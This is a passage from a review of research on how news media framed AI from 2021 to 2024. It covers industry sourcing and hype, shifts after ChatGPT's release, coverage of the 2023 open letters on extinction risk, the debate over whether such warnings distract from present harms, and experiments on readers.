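Bengio is also hard to classify, since he campaigned against autonomous weapons throughout these years. Dandurand and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that calls for "responsible" AI still present the technology as inevitable. By that standard, only sources who doubt the need for AI at all would count as critical, which is a demanding test. Their narrower finding that social scientists who study technology hardly appeared is sounder. Gingras, one of the best known in Quebec, appeared in seven articles in ten years.

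### Invested sources, July 2021 to June 2022

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) directly measured what the Canadian researchers had inferred from job titles. They recorded whether each article quoted anyone with a stake in the AI product it discussed, regardless of whether that person worked for a company or a university. They studied 208 articles that mentioned AI in the title or first paragraph, published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, the last full year before ChatGPT. Three graduate students coded 40 variables, with alpha generally above 0.8.

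The coders judged whether each article gave more weight to AI's benefits or to its costs, which included risks, problems and technical failures. Benefits got more weight in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent. The rest were balanced or mentioned neither.

| Group of articles | Number | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested and other sources | 115 | 46% | 32% |
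| No invested source | 41 | 12% | 71% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| The New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| The Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |

Four in five articles quoted at least one source with a stake in the product, and a quarter of all articles quoted only such sources. Company employees appeared in 155 articles, or 75 per cent. Experts from outside companies appeared in 134, and 43 per cent of those articles were mainly about benefits, compared with 51 per cent of articles with company sources. Vicsek and colleagues partly attribute the small difference to outside researchers often describing systems they were building themselves. This is a good reason to code a source's stake in the product as well as the employer, since coding only the employer would make independent experts seem nearly as enthusiastic as company employees.

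Articles that quoted other kinds of source tended to be gloomier. Costs were the main focus of 56 per cent of the articles that quoted former employees of technology companies, such as Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed from its ethical AI team after a dispute. Costs were also the main focus of 63 per cent of those that quoted politicians or officials. Activists appeared in only eight articles, seven of which were mainly about costs.

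### Does industry sourcing produce hype?

Critics usually say that reporters depend on companies for news about AI, that companies oversell it, and that readers end up expecting too much. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute and a co-author of the British factsheet, made a similar argument. A review of 30 published studies supports him: Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues found mostly positive assessments and an economic slant. The fall from 71 per cent to 12 per cent in the table above also appears to confirm the argument.

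It shows a strong association between sources and tone, but the subject of a story can determine both. Suppose a company launches a phone with a new AI assistant. The reporter needs to know what the assistant does, what it costs and when it goes on sale. Only the company can answer, and it will have an executive ready to talk that morning. An independent engineer could test the assistant and give a better opinion of it in a month, but by then the launch is no longer news. The article will therefore quote the company, and it will sound mildly favourable because it reports the launch of a product meant to be useful.

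Suppose police arrest the wrong man because of a facial recognition system. The reporter calls the man, his lawyer and perhaps a campaign group, and the company declines to comment. The article has no invested source and a grim tone, but neither caused the other. Cases like this may largely explain why seven of the eight articles with activists were negative.

In Chuan and colleagues' sample, an article's tone was closely related to its subject. Of the 143 articles mainly about business and the economy, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 only risks. If subject had no bearing on tone, those numbers would have been about 34 and 32. Business stories were also more likely than others to be about a single event, while stories about threats tended to discuss AI in general. A product launch involves a specific event and a company that can publicise it, while the idea that AI might one day escape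 human control involves neither.

Differences between newspapers could also distort the comparison, because The Wall Street Journal was by far the most favourable of the three and supplied nearly half the articles. But they can't fully explain why the share of mainly favourable articles differs by 59 percentage points between articles with only invested sources and those with none. The widest gap between any two newspapers is 29 points, and if tone depended only on the newspaper, no two groups of articles could differ by more than that.

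The corpus included opinion columns, which may account for some of the rest. Columnists can argue a case without quoting anyone, and the group with no invested source includes articles that quoted nobody. A better test would compare reports of the same product launch with and without an independent source, but none of these studies did that.

Reporters can also disagree with the people they quote. Of the 52 articles that quoted only invested sources, 11 still gave more weight to costs. Vicsek and colleagues read these closely and found that the journalists had supplied the criticism themselves. The share giving more weight to costs was 38 per cent in The New York Times and 7 per cent in The Wall Street Journal. Each percentage represents only a handful of articles, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a newsroom's habits affect whether its coverage offsets a one-sided list of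 sources.

Coverage can also be favourable without being hype, as in a report that software has made invoices quicker to check. Vicsek and colleagues counted only grandiose expectations as hype, such as comparisons of AI with fire or electricity. They coded separately for disappointment, meaning statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. Most articles contained neither, but disappointment was considerably more common than hype. It could run through a whole article, as in a July 2021 New York Times piece on IBM's faded ambitions for Watson. Hype usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone with a stake in the product. Even The Wall Street Journal, the most favourable of the three, ran articles attacking AI hype.

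This is a serious reply to the charge, but it covers one year and three newspapers that are probably more critical than most. The year was also unusually quiet, falling in a dip between peaks in the number of AI articles the three newspapers published in 2019 and 2023. Vicsek and colleagues count a period as a hype phase only if attention is rising and the language is inflated, so a year in the dip was unlikely to qualify. Disappointment of this kind also depends on earlier promises, which someone must have published. Gebru, quoted by the Reuters Institute, complained that news organisations hype AI in good years without checking what they wrote decades before.

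A longer study by researchers at Manchester and Groningen also found coverage of AI more critical than is usually claimed, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. The researchers looked at The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. That period includes the first ten months after ChatGPT's release, so the study can't confirm what coverage was like before the release.

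Invested sources seem to have had the most freedom when articles discussed the future. Ninety per cent of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied were mainly about the present, but 41 per cent also compared it with the future, and most of these comparisons were hopeful. Articles with only invested sources were almost four times as likely to predict improvement as articles with none. Reporters can, at least in principle, check what a product does today but not a forecast, and the people most willing to make forecasts are often raising money for what they predict.

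The original British study suggests a version of the charge that these replies don't answer, which is that industry's influence lies mostly in which stories get written. Quoting the maker is ordinary reporting once an editor has decided to cover a product launch, but no editor has to devote nearly 60 per cent of AI coverage to products, announcements and initiatives. A company that can set the subject has less need to control how it is described. J. Scott Brennen, the lead author, linked the pattern to newsrooms' cuts in specialist science and technology reporting, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Reporters with less time and less technical knowledge will naturally write more of the stories that arrive ready to use. Counting the sources within each story would miss much of this influence.

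### Few mentions of extinction

Threats to humanity's existence came up in only a few of the 208 articles from 2021 and 2022. Vicsek and colleagues chart every type of cost that reached 5 per cent of the corpus, and this one is absent, so it appeared in at most ten articles. Another category, covering unforeseen risks and AI as a "run-away train", reached 9 per cent, or about 19 articles. Some of those may have covered catastrophic risk from a loss of human control, but the category is too broad to tell how many.

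The critical articles seldom mentioned extinction either, so industry sourcing probably isn't the only reason it got little coverage. The most common complaint, found in 53 per cent of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Concerns about power and regulation came next at 27 per cent, then bias and inequality at 25 per cent. Mass unemployment, a common topic in the 2010s, appeared in five articles. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used them were usually mocking the idea or accusing someone of hype.

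Criticism of this kind undercuts warnings of catastrophe. If AI systems are clunky and oversold, readers have reason to worry about wasted money or a wrongful arrest, but less reason to worry about a machine that nobody can stop. In June 2022 The Washington Post published an article in which Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had both worked on AI ethics at Google, urged scientists to stop claiming to build "über-intelligence" and the media to stop falling for seemingly magical systems. The article attacked the industry harshly but gave readers no reason to fear extinction. Two days earlier Christine Emba, a columnist at the same newspaper, had wondered whether people might finally have "spawned something we cannot govern". Vicsek and colleagues found very few other warnings like hers.

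The study also leaves open whether a warning of extinction should count as hype. Some scholars speak of "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI's future abilities with an emphasis on disaster. Vicsek and colleagues left it out of their definition, partly because they found so few examples. Calling a warning hype implies that it exaggerates, which a content analysis cannot establish.

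The year's scepticism about AI's abilities soon looked mistaken. On 29 June 2022, the day before the study period ended, The Wall Street Journal reported that researchers thought it was time to "reset expectations" of AI after years of corporate promises. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later.

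## Late 2022 and 2023: how ChatGPT changed the framing

News about AI multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On the 18 free news sites that Ryazanov and colleagues searched, the average rose from 132 articles a month in the six months before the release to 842 in the six months after. That is a little over sixfold, though their abstract calls it tenfold. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, and this could explain some of the growth, but probably not much. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, used a different database to collect AI headlines from ten European and American newspapers over nearly the same twelve months. Their count rose from 273 to 1,409, just over fivefold.

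Some newsrooms had hardly covered AI before ChatGPT's release. Only about 1 per cent of Fox News's articles in Ryazanov and colleagues' corpus date from its first six months. Forbes had published the most before the release, yet its coverage still grew more than sixfold, and BuzzFeed's roughly tripled. The Münchner Merkur, a German regional paper, ran nearly 38 times as many AI headlines as before. La Voz de Galicia, a Spanish regional paper that already followed AI closely, nearly doubled its output.

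This complicates any comparison of tone before and after the release. If the newcomers write about danger more often than Forbes does, the share of alarming coverage will rise even if no outlet changes how it covers AI. Ryazanov and colleagues report their results on danger only for the whole corpus, not for each site, so they can't rule this out.

The Columbia Journalism Review compared the amount of chatbot coverage with the amount of Bitcoin coverage in 2021. It linked the "breathless" tone to falling advertising revenue, smaller newsrooms and the need for search traffic.

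### AI as tool, agent and speaker

Ryazanov and colleagues studied what AI does in these articles by applying frame semantics, which labels who does what to whom, to the 49,120 sentences that mention AI. Their parser labelled 420,155 semantic frames in those sentences, using the frames and roles defined in FrameNet, a database compiled by linguists.

Take an invented sentence: "Researchers warn that AI could destroy humanity." It contains at least two frames.

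| Frame | Word that evokes it | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | "warn" | Speaker: researchers. Message: that AI could destroy humanity |
| Destroying | "destroy" | Destroyer: AI. Thing destroyed: humanity |

The researchers counted AI as filling a role only if the role contained little besides the word "AI". In a warning that AI could destroy humanity, AI is the destroyer, but it has no role in the warning itself because it is only part of the message. In "Doctors use AI to read scans", it would be the instrument. The labels don't record whether anyone believes the statement, so "No serious researcher warns that AI could destroy humanity" would still count as a warning. A follow-up sentence such as "It could happen within decades" would not be counted, because it doesn't name AI.

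Ryazanov and colleagues then compared how often each frame and role appeared before and after the release, and read samples of the sentences behind the biggest changes. The roles AI filled hardly changed. The percentages below, calculated from the study's counts, are shares of all the roles AI filled.

| Role of AI in the sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument that someone uses | 9.1% | 8.2% |
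| Something that has a capability | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| Helper | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Agent that acts on purpose | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Something that influences something else | 0.6% | 1.0% |

Only the increase in the last row is statistically significant. At least on these sites, coverage did not shift from portraying AI as a tool to portraying it as an agent after ChatGPT's release.

Only three of ChatGPT's ten most common roles were also among the ten most common for AI. Most of the others involved communication, with people making requests and ChatGPT replying. Yet sentences that described AI as thinking, believing or speaking fell from 3.2 to 2.3 per cent of all sentences about AI after the release. The drop seems to be due to a fad in the summer of 2022, when the sites ran many items about what image generators "think" a celebrity will look like in old age. These items supplied more than a fifth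 of the humanising sentences before the release. Two coders, a computer scientist and a social scientist, checked samples of such sentences and agreed on only 65 per cent of the earlier ones and 60 per cent of the later ones. The computer scientist tended to see technical vocabulary where the social scientist saw human qualities.

Quotations and mentions of people in charge also became more common. Frames for making a statement rose from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent of all frames, and frames for leadership rose from 0.6 to 1.1 per cent. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT, as a commercial product, worsened the industry dominance that Brennen, Howard and Nielsen had found in British coverage. That is plausible, but the leadership frame covers prime ministers as well as chief executives, and the study by Ryazanov and colleagues did not identify the speakers.

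### More danger, and AI more often its cause

Ryazanov and colleagues classed 19 frames to do with risk, harm, weapons, deception and crime as danger frames. The share of articles with at least one of them rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent after ChatGPT's release. Part of that increase may have occurred because the average article also mentioned AI more often (11.8 times, up from 8.8), which gave it more chances to include a danger frame. But danger frames also rose as a share of all frames, from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent, which longer discussions of AI wouldn't produce by themselves.

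The number of AI articles with a danger frame rose from about 50 a month to about 380. General news readers would have noticed a large change, but the change would have seemed modest to anyone who read only AI news.

Warnings tripled as a share of all frames, and mentions of risky situations nearly doubled. But frames about weapons, the military, killing or catastrophe did not rise significantly.

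The two coders also read 200 danger sentences from before the release and 200 from after. They recorded whether each sentence presented AI as the source of the danger, a protection against it, or neither.

| AI's part in the danger | Before (first / second coder) | After (first / second coder) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | 35% / 31% | 64% / 67.5% |
| Neither, or unclear | 37% / 40% | 18.5% / 18% |
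| Protection against it | 28% / 29% | 17.5% / 14.5% |

Before ChatGPT, sentences that mentioned both AI and danger presented AI as the remedy nearly as often as the cause. Afterwards, they presented it as the cause about four times as often as the remedy. This is the study's strongest evidence that the framing changed. The coders agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.68 for the earlier sentences and 0.64 for the later ones.

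### British headlines in early 2023

Roe and Perkins (2023) collected 671 British headlines about AI from 1 January to 30 May 2023 for *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*. The monthly total rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. They developed themes from the headlines, without starting from a codebook, and assigned each headline to one theme.

| Theme | Example | Headlines | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
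| Impending danger | "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" | 248 | 37% |
| Explanation | "ChatGPT set for upgrade to turn words into video" | 173 | 26% |
| Positive capabilities | An AI doctor with better advice than a GP | 89 | 13% |
| Negative capabilities | "Cleverest chatbot flunks French philosophy exam" | 77 | 11% |
| Experiment | A reporter who used ChatGPT as a secretary for a week | 28 | 4% |
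| Humour | A Eurovision song by ChatGPT | 24 | 4% |
| Unclassified | "Me, myself and AI" | 32 | 5% |

Roe and Perkins conclude that the press often sensationalised AI and that only a minority of headlines were positive. Their counts support the second conclusion. But all the headlines date from after ChatGPT's release, so the study can't show that ChatGPT made British headlines more negative. Roe and Perkins also report no test of agreement between coders, and their table contains at least one error. It lists no headlines about negative capabilities for The Times, although the philosophy exam headline comes from that paper.

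A count of alarming headlines isn't enough to show sensationalism. One of Roe and Perkins's examples of impending danger is a Telegraph headline about OpenAI's chief executive, who had told American senators that AI could cause significant harm. A newspaper could hardly have reported the hearing without that warning. Roe and Perkins object that imminent destruction was not an accurate assessment of the risks, but that is a judgement about AI, and many of the 248 headlines weren't about destruction.

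### Newspapers in other languages

Sanguinetti and Palomo compared English, French, German and Spanish headlines from before and after ChatGPT's release, using one national and one regional newspaper from each of five countries. Positive sentiment fell by 26 per cent and negative sentiment rose by 59 per cent, but positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones in both periods.

Sanguinetti and Palomo also built an index of "AI anxiety" from nine features of a headline. A headline scores higher if, for example, AI is the grammatical subject, the verb normally describes a human action, or the wording refers to the future. The index rose by 61 per cent in the regional papers and fell by 7 per cent in the national ones. The regional papers had mostly come to the subject late, and the researchers suspect that these papers lacked the expertise for balanced coverage.

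But the index measures style as much as fear. An invented headline such as "Will ChatGPT plan your next holiday?" would gain points for its question, its future tense and its pronoun. A sober report that a named scientist expects human extinction would lose points for the name, because the index counts concrete people and places as calming. The joint reliability of the nine features is also low, at 0.59 on a statistic called McDonald's omega, for which researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

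In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of a moral panic (a burst of intense and mostly negative public discussion) about ChatGPT in the Netherlands. They analysed 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that 11 outlets published between January and October 2023, and surveyed members of the public several times. They found no clear sign of a panic in the coverage or the surveys, and exposure to the news did not in the end affect people's views of ChatGPT's impact on society. Because the articles begin in January, the study can show whether coverage became more negative during 2023, but not how it differed from coverage before ChatGPT's release.

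João Magalhães and Rik Smit's Manchester and Groningen study, published in *Digital Journalism*, examined three newspapers, one each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. According to the University of Manchester, it found "open-ended technological inevitability" where critics of the press see hype. The newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as undecided. In what Magalhães and Smit call a drama, governments, companies, experts and citizens fought over that course, and journalists took part in the struggle as well as reporting it.

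Even so, Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and should have given more space to people who had long called for radical resistance. This criticism doesn't quite fit coverage of catastrophic risk. All three newspapers commonly made frightening comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons or climate change. But a campaigner who wants to halt AI development may use the same comparisons to deny that the technology is inevitable, since governments have sometimes limited nuclear weapons.

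### Why the studies disagree about tone

Ryazanov and colleagues describe a more alarmist press, while Dubèl and colleagues found no clear panic. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes coverage as mostly neutral to positive, based on 24,827 English-language articles from January 2018 to November 2023 that mention large language models or a well-known example of one. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things.

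| Study | News studied | Text scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free sites, six months either side of the release | Sentences that mention AI | More danger |
| Roe and Perkins | British outlets, January to May 2023 | Headlines | Danger the largest theme, no earlier baseline |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | Ten newspapers, six months either side of the release | Headlines | More negative, still mostly positive |
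| Xian and colleagues | 703 outlets, 2018 to November 2023 | Articles | Mostly neutral to positive |
| Dubèl and colleagues | 11 Dutch outlets, January to October 2023 | Sentences that name ChatGPT | No clear panic |

Coverage can become more negative while staying mostly positive, as it did in the ten newspapers Sanguinetti and Palomo studied. Such coverage will appear positive in a study that reports only the average over several years, and increasingly negative in one that reports only the change.

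The choice of outlets matters at least as much. PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, supplied 3,076 of the articles that Xian and colleagues collected, or about 12 per cent. PR Newswire alone supplied 15 times as many as The New York Times. Press releases don't usually contain bad news about a company's own products. In the same corpus, articles on regulation and security were neutral to negative, and business articles were more positive, so the overall tone depends heavily on how many business articles a researcher includes.

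Headlines tend to exaggerate the alarm in any one story because they are written to attract clicks and leave out the article's qualifications. But counting every article that mentions danger anywhere can exaggerate how much of the coverage is about danger, since a long article has many chances to mention one, while a headline has room for only one idea.

The scoring method can even change a result from positive to negative. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite an El País headline, "Artificial intelligence to detect breast cancer in the poorest women". A program that adds up the emotional value of individual words may score it as negative because of "cancer" and "poorest", though most readers would think it good news about AI. Dubèl and colleagues avoided this problem by using a program that rates the attitude towards ChatGPT in each sentence and ignores the mood of the rest. Its ratings agreed well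 with a human coder's on 100 sentences (an alpha of 0.78). Still, the choice between word lists and context can't explain all the disagreement between studies, because Sanguinetti and Palomo tried both and each showed headlines becoming more negative. Newer tools can also fail. A research group tried to analyse European coverage from 2013 to 2023 with ChatGPT itself, and reported the failure in AlgorithmWatch's *How Not to*.

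Warning readers is also different from taking a negative tone. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American articles drew a cautionary moral more often than articles from other regions, by 15 percentage points. The gap shrank to 5 points after adjustment for the more negative tone of North American news.

### How much of the danger was extinction

Most of these findings concern danger of any kind, from cheating in exams to the end of the human race. Roe and Perkins put the headline about a quarter of jobs in the same theme as "Elon Musk to launch 'TruthGPT' after warning of danger of 'annihilation'". The share of headlines they read as warnings of catastrophe is therefore at most 37 per cent, and probably far lower. Sanguinetti and Palomo asked a language model whether each headline suggested that AI could escape human control, but they merged the answer into their index. In Dubèl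 and colleagues' study, a sentence that contrasts harmless ChatGPT with a future AI that kills everyone could count as favourable.

Ryazanov and colleagues counted extinction separately in an appendix. Their coders examined 200 danger sentences from each period, and the table below breaks down the ones in which they identified AI as the source of danger.

| Danger from AI | Before (first / second coder) | After (first / second coder) |
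|---|---|---|
| Existential: extinction, danger to humanity | 23 / 21 | 33 / 35 |
| Broad or unspecified | 26 / 32 | 56 / 61 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 / 4 | 17 / 16 |
| Jobs | 6 / 5 | 11 / 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 / 0 | 11 / 7 |
| Total | 70 / 62 | 128 / 135 |

Existential danger rose from about 11 to 17 per cent of the danger sentences. With samples this small, the first coder's increase could easily be chance, and the second coder's is barely statistically significant. Danger sentences also became a larger share of the coverage, so existential sentences roughly doubled as a share of all sentences about AI, from perhaps 1.6 to 3.2 per cent. That estimate assumes that few sentences contained more than one danger frame.

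After ChatGPT's release, mentions of other dangers grew faster than mentions of existential danger. The existential share of sentences that described AI as a source of danger fell from a third to a quarter. Vague references to AI's "risks" or "dangers" increased most. Some of the people quoted may have meant extinction and others fraud, and a coder can't tell which from the sentence alone. The share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks, stayed at about 1.9 per cent, although the number of such articles rose from 15 to 100.

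German newspapers also seem to have focused mostly on risks other than catastrophe. Researchers coded about 3,800 articles published in 13 papers between November 2022 and July 2024. The main risk frames, according to conference notes on snurb.info, were risks to information, risks to society and risk in general.

It is also unclear how much of the increase in extinction talk was due to ChatGPT. The six months after its release include the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Ryazanov and colleagues' corpus ends a day after the extinction statement of 30 May. They did not divide the later sentences by month, so many of the 33 or 35 sentences about existential risk could be reports of those warnings.

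## 2023: the open letters put extinction in the headlines

At the end of March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the 2015 letters, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), does not contain the word "extinction". It asks whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take all the jobs, whether they should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. The institute also wanted audits, watermarks and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that other AI research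 could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The full text reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), it was so short because the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Its brevity also meant that an executive could sign it without promising to change anything, whereas the March letter had asked companies to stop work.

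The statement doesn't estimate how likely extinction is. But the heading of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", and The Independent's headline was "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn". The newspaper's wording is closer to the press release than to the sentence the experts signed.

### How signatories became sources

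Much of the coverage was about who had signed. Fortune (2023) opened its report on the March letter with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and put the number of signatories at more than 1,100. They included the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The Decoder also listed researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models. The institute's website now shows 31,810 signatures. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Meta's Yann LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the institute then began to verify new names.

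The May statement had fewer signatories, but more of them ran leading laboratories. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed. This time Fortune (2023) opened with Altman and named Hinton and Bengio further down.

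The centre planned to publicize the signatories to show how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. Reporters could attribute the warning to Altman without speaking to him. They could also quote the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, who told Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, by email that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (*Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

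Joint statements complicate source counts. An article that attributes the May statement to eight signatories has eight unique sources but only one quotation. If five of the eight run companies, industry dominates the count of sources but barely affects the count of quotations.

Hinton was harder still to classify. At the start of May he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and his departure became a news story. While still at Google, he had said it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. His warning was much the same after he left, but a coder who sorts sources by employer would move him out of industry in May. Descriptions of him varied too. In mid-May an Oxford University web page called him "the Google engineer", two weeks later Fortune called him a former Google engineer, and the Center for AI Safety listed him as an emeritus professor.

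### Extinction in the British press

Most studies of 2023 coverage count AI news in general, but Horváthová (2025) looked only for stories about existential risk. Her master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, covers British newspapers from 30 November 2022 to 30 May 2023. She searched the LexisNexis database for articles that combined "artificial intelligence" or a similar term with a word such as "extinction", "doomsday", "rogue" or "singularity".

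The search returned 423 articles. The researcher read them and discarded more than half because they were not about the subject, which left 196 from 33 newspapers. The Daily Mail published 32 of these, The Independent 31 and The Guardian 30. The weekly number of articles rose over the six months and peaked in May, but most of the articles mentioned existential risk only in passing.

Her study period ended on the day the extinction statement appeared, so the May peak probably had more to do with Hinton's departure and politicians' meetings with AI executives, both of which come up in the articles she analysed. Her definition of existential risk also included autonomous weapons, so the figure of 196 overstates the number of stories about extinction. She did not count all the AI articles the newspapers published, so the share of AI coverage that dealt with existential risk can't be calculated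 from her figures.

From the 196 she chose five for critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language reflects and supports power.

| Newspaper | Headline (shortened) | Treatment of existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Mail | "Could AI destroy humanity?" | Endorses the fear and suggests abandoning AI development |
| The Independent | "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn" | Reports the May statement |
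| The Guardian | "The apocalypse isn't coming" | Opinion piece that calls the idea a distraction and a form of advertising |
| The Times | "6 ways to contain AI" | Two Oxford professors argue that humans are still in control |
| The Herald | "Scottish politicians will soon need to tackle AI" | Mentions it briefly, then turns to disinformation and Scottish industry |

Horváthová found that the articles promoted a small group of people with a stake in the technology, above all Musk, Altman and Hinton. They tended to present academics and company leaders as a single group of "experts". A typical article quoted an influential person on extinction, gave few details of how it might happen and moved on to another subject. In her view, only the Guardian piece really questioned the motives of the people giving the warnings, although the Daily Mail accused Silicon Valley of cynically following money.

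All the sources in the five articles were men from richer Western countries. The articles included no feminist perspectives and few specialists from outside computer science, the AI industry and government. None mentioned effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on existential risk, although all five named people or organisations that Horváthová links to it. Some of those links are doubtful. For example, she wrongly says that Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Life Institute.

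Five articles chosen for their variety can't show how often any group was quoted, and the dissertation gives no figures for how common each voice or theme was. Horváthová describes her politics as left-wing and says she began the project because she had noticed the media's focus on distant apocalypses. Women were quoted elsewhere in the coverage of the letters, and some of the best-known objections to the March letter came from four women whose research it cited.

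### The charge that extinction is a distraction

The four were Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks. But they said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they described the harms of AI as "real and present" and blamed the people and corporations that deploy it.

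Mitchell went further in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, whose major donors included Musk's foundation. She added that ignoring harms that were already happening was a privilege some people didn't have.

Other critics made similar arguments after Hinton's departure and the May statement. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, objected to "sci-fi" being "dressed up as science" and called for attention to today's problems. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm*, Alex Hanna and Bender listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat. The ethicists quoted in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* also blamed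 reporters for inviting predictions of disaster.

Nature argued in a June editorial that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also said that talk of doomsday lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

Some critics doubted that the signatories meant what they had signed. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if industry leaders believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair challenge to a chief executive, though one who expects rivals to carry on may see little point in stopping alone. It is a weaker challenge to the many academics who signed, because they had no data centres to close.

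The usual reply is that people can worry about both extinction and current harms. The Center for AI Safety said in its press release that it was crucial to address harms people were already suffering. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that both kinds of harm deserve discussion and that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction.

Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre on existential risk, answered Nature in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He concluded that those who want to set the danger aside carry the heavier burden of proof. Price also argued that the probabilities in this case are far from tiny and that leading AI scientists take them seriously, in reply to the possible objection that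 the same logic would make any wild prediction worth attention if the disaster were big enough. His argument is a good reason for newspapers not to dismiss the subject, but it doesn't settle how much space an editor should give it or what to leave out.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds to the claim about hype by arguing that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, in which case the fear need not have caused the investment. Companies also had commercial reasons to discuss immediate harms, which can damage their brands. The paper accepts, however, that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

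The argument continued in November 2023, when the British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The Guardian had just reported that the government's emphasis on apocalyptic risk could help AI businesses. But Aidan Gomez, one of the businessmen attending, sided with the critics in *AI doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger it already poses*, warning that doomsday scenarios distracted from immediate risks such as mass-produced misinformation. According to Brookings, policymakers had shifted their focus away from existential risk by the Paris summit of 2025.

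### Testing the charge on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the charge with three online experiments. They took real headlines with their opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times to keep the style consistent across topics. Participants saw five items about existential risk, five about immediate harms or five about benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

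The experiments took place in February, May and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The table shows how existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a result with a p-value below 0.05 as unlikely to be due to chance.

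| Rating (scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
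| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

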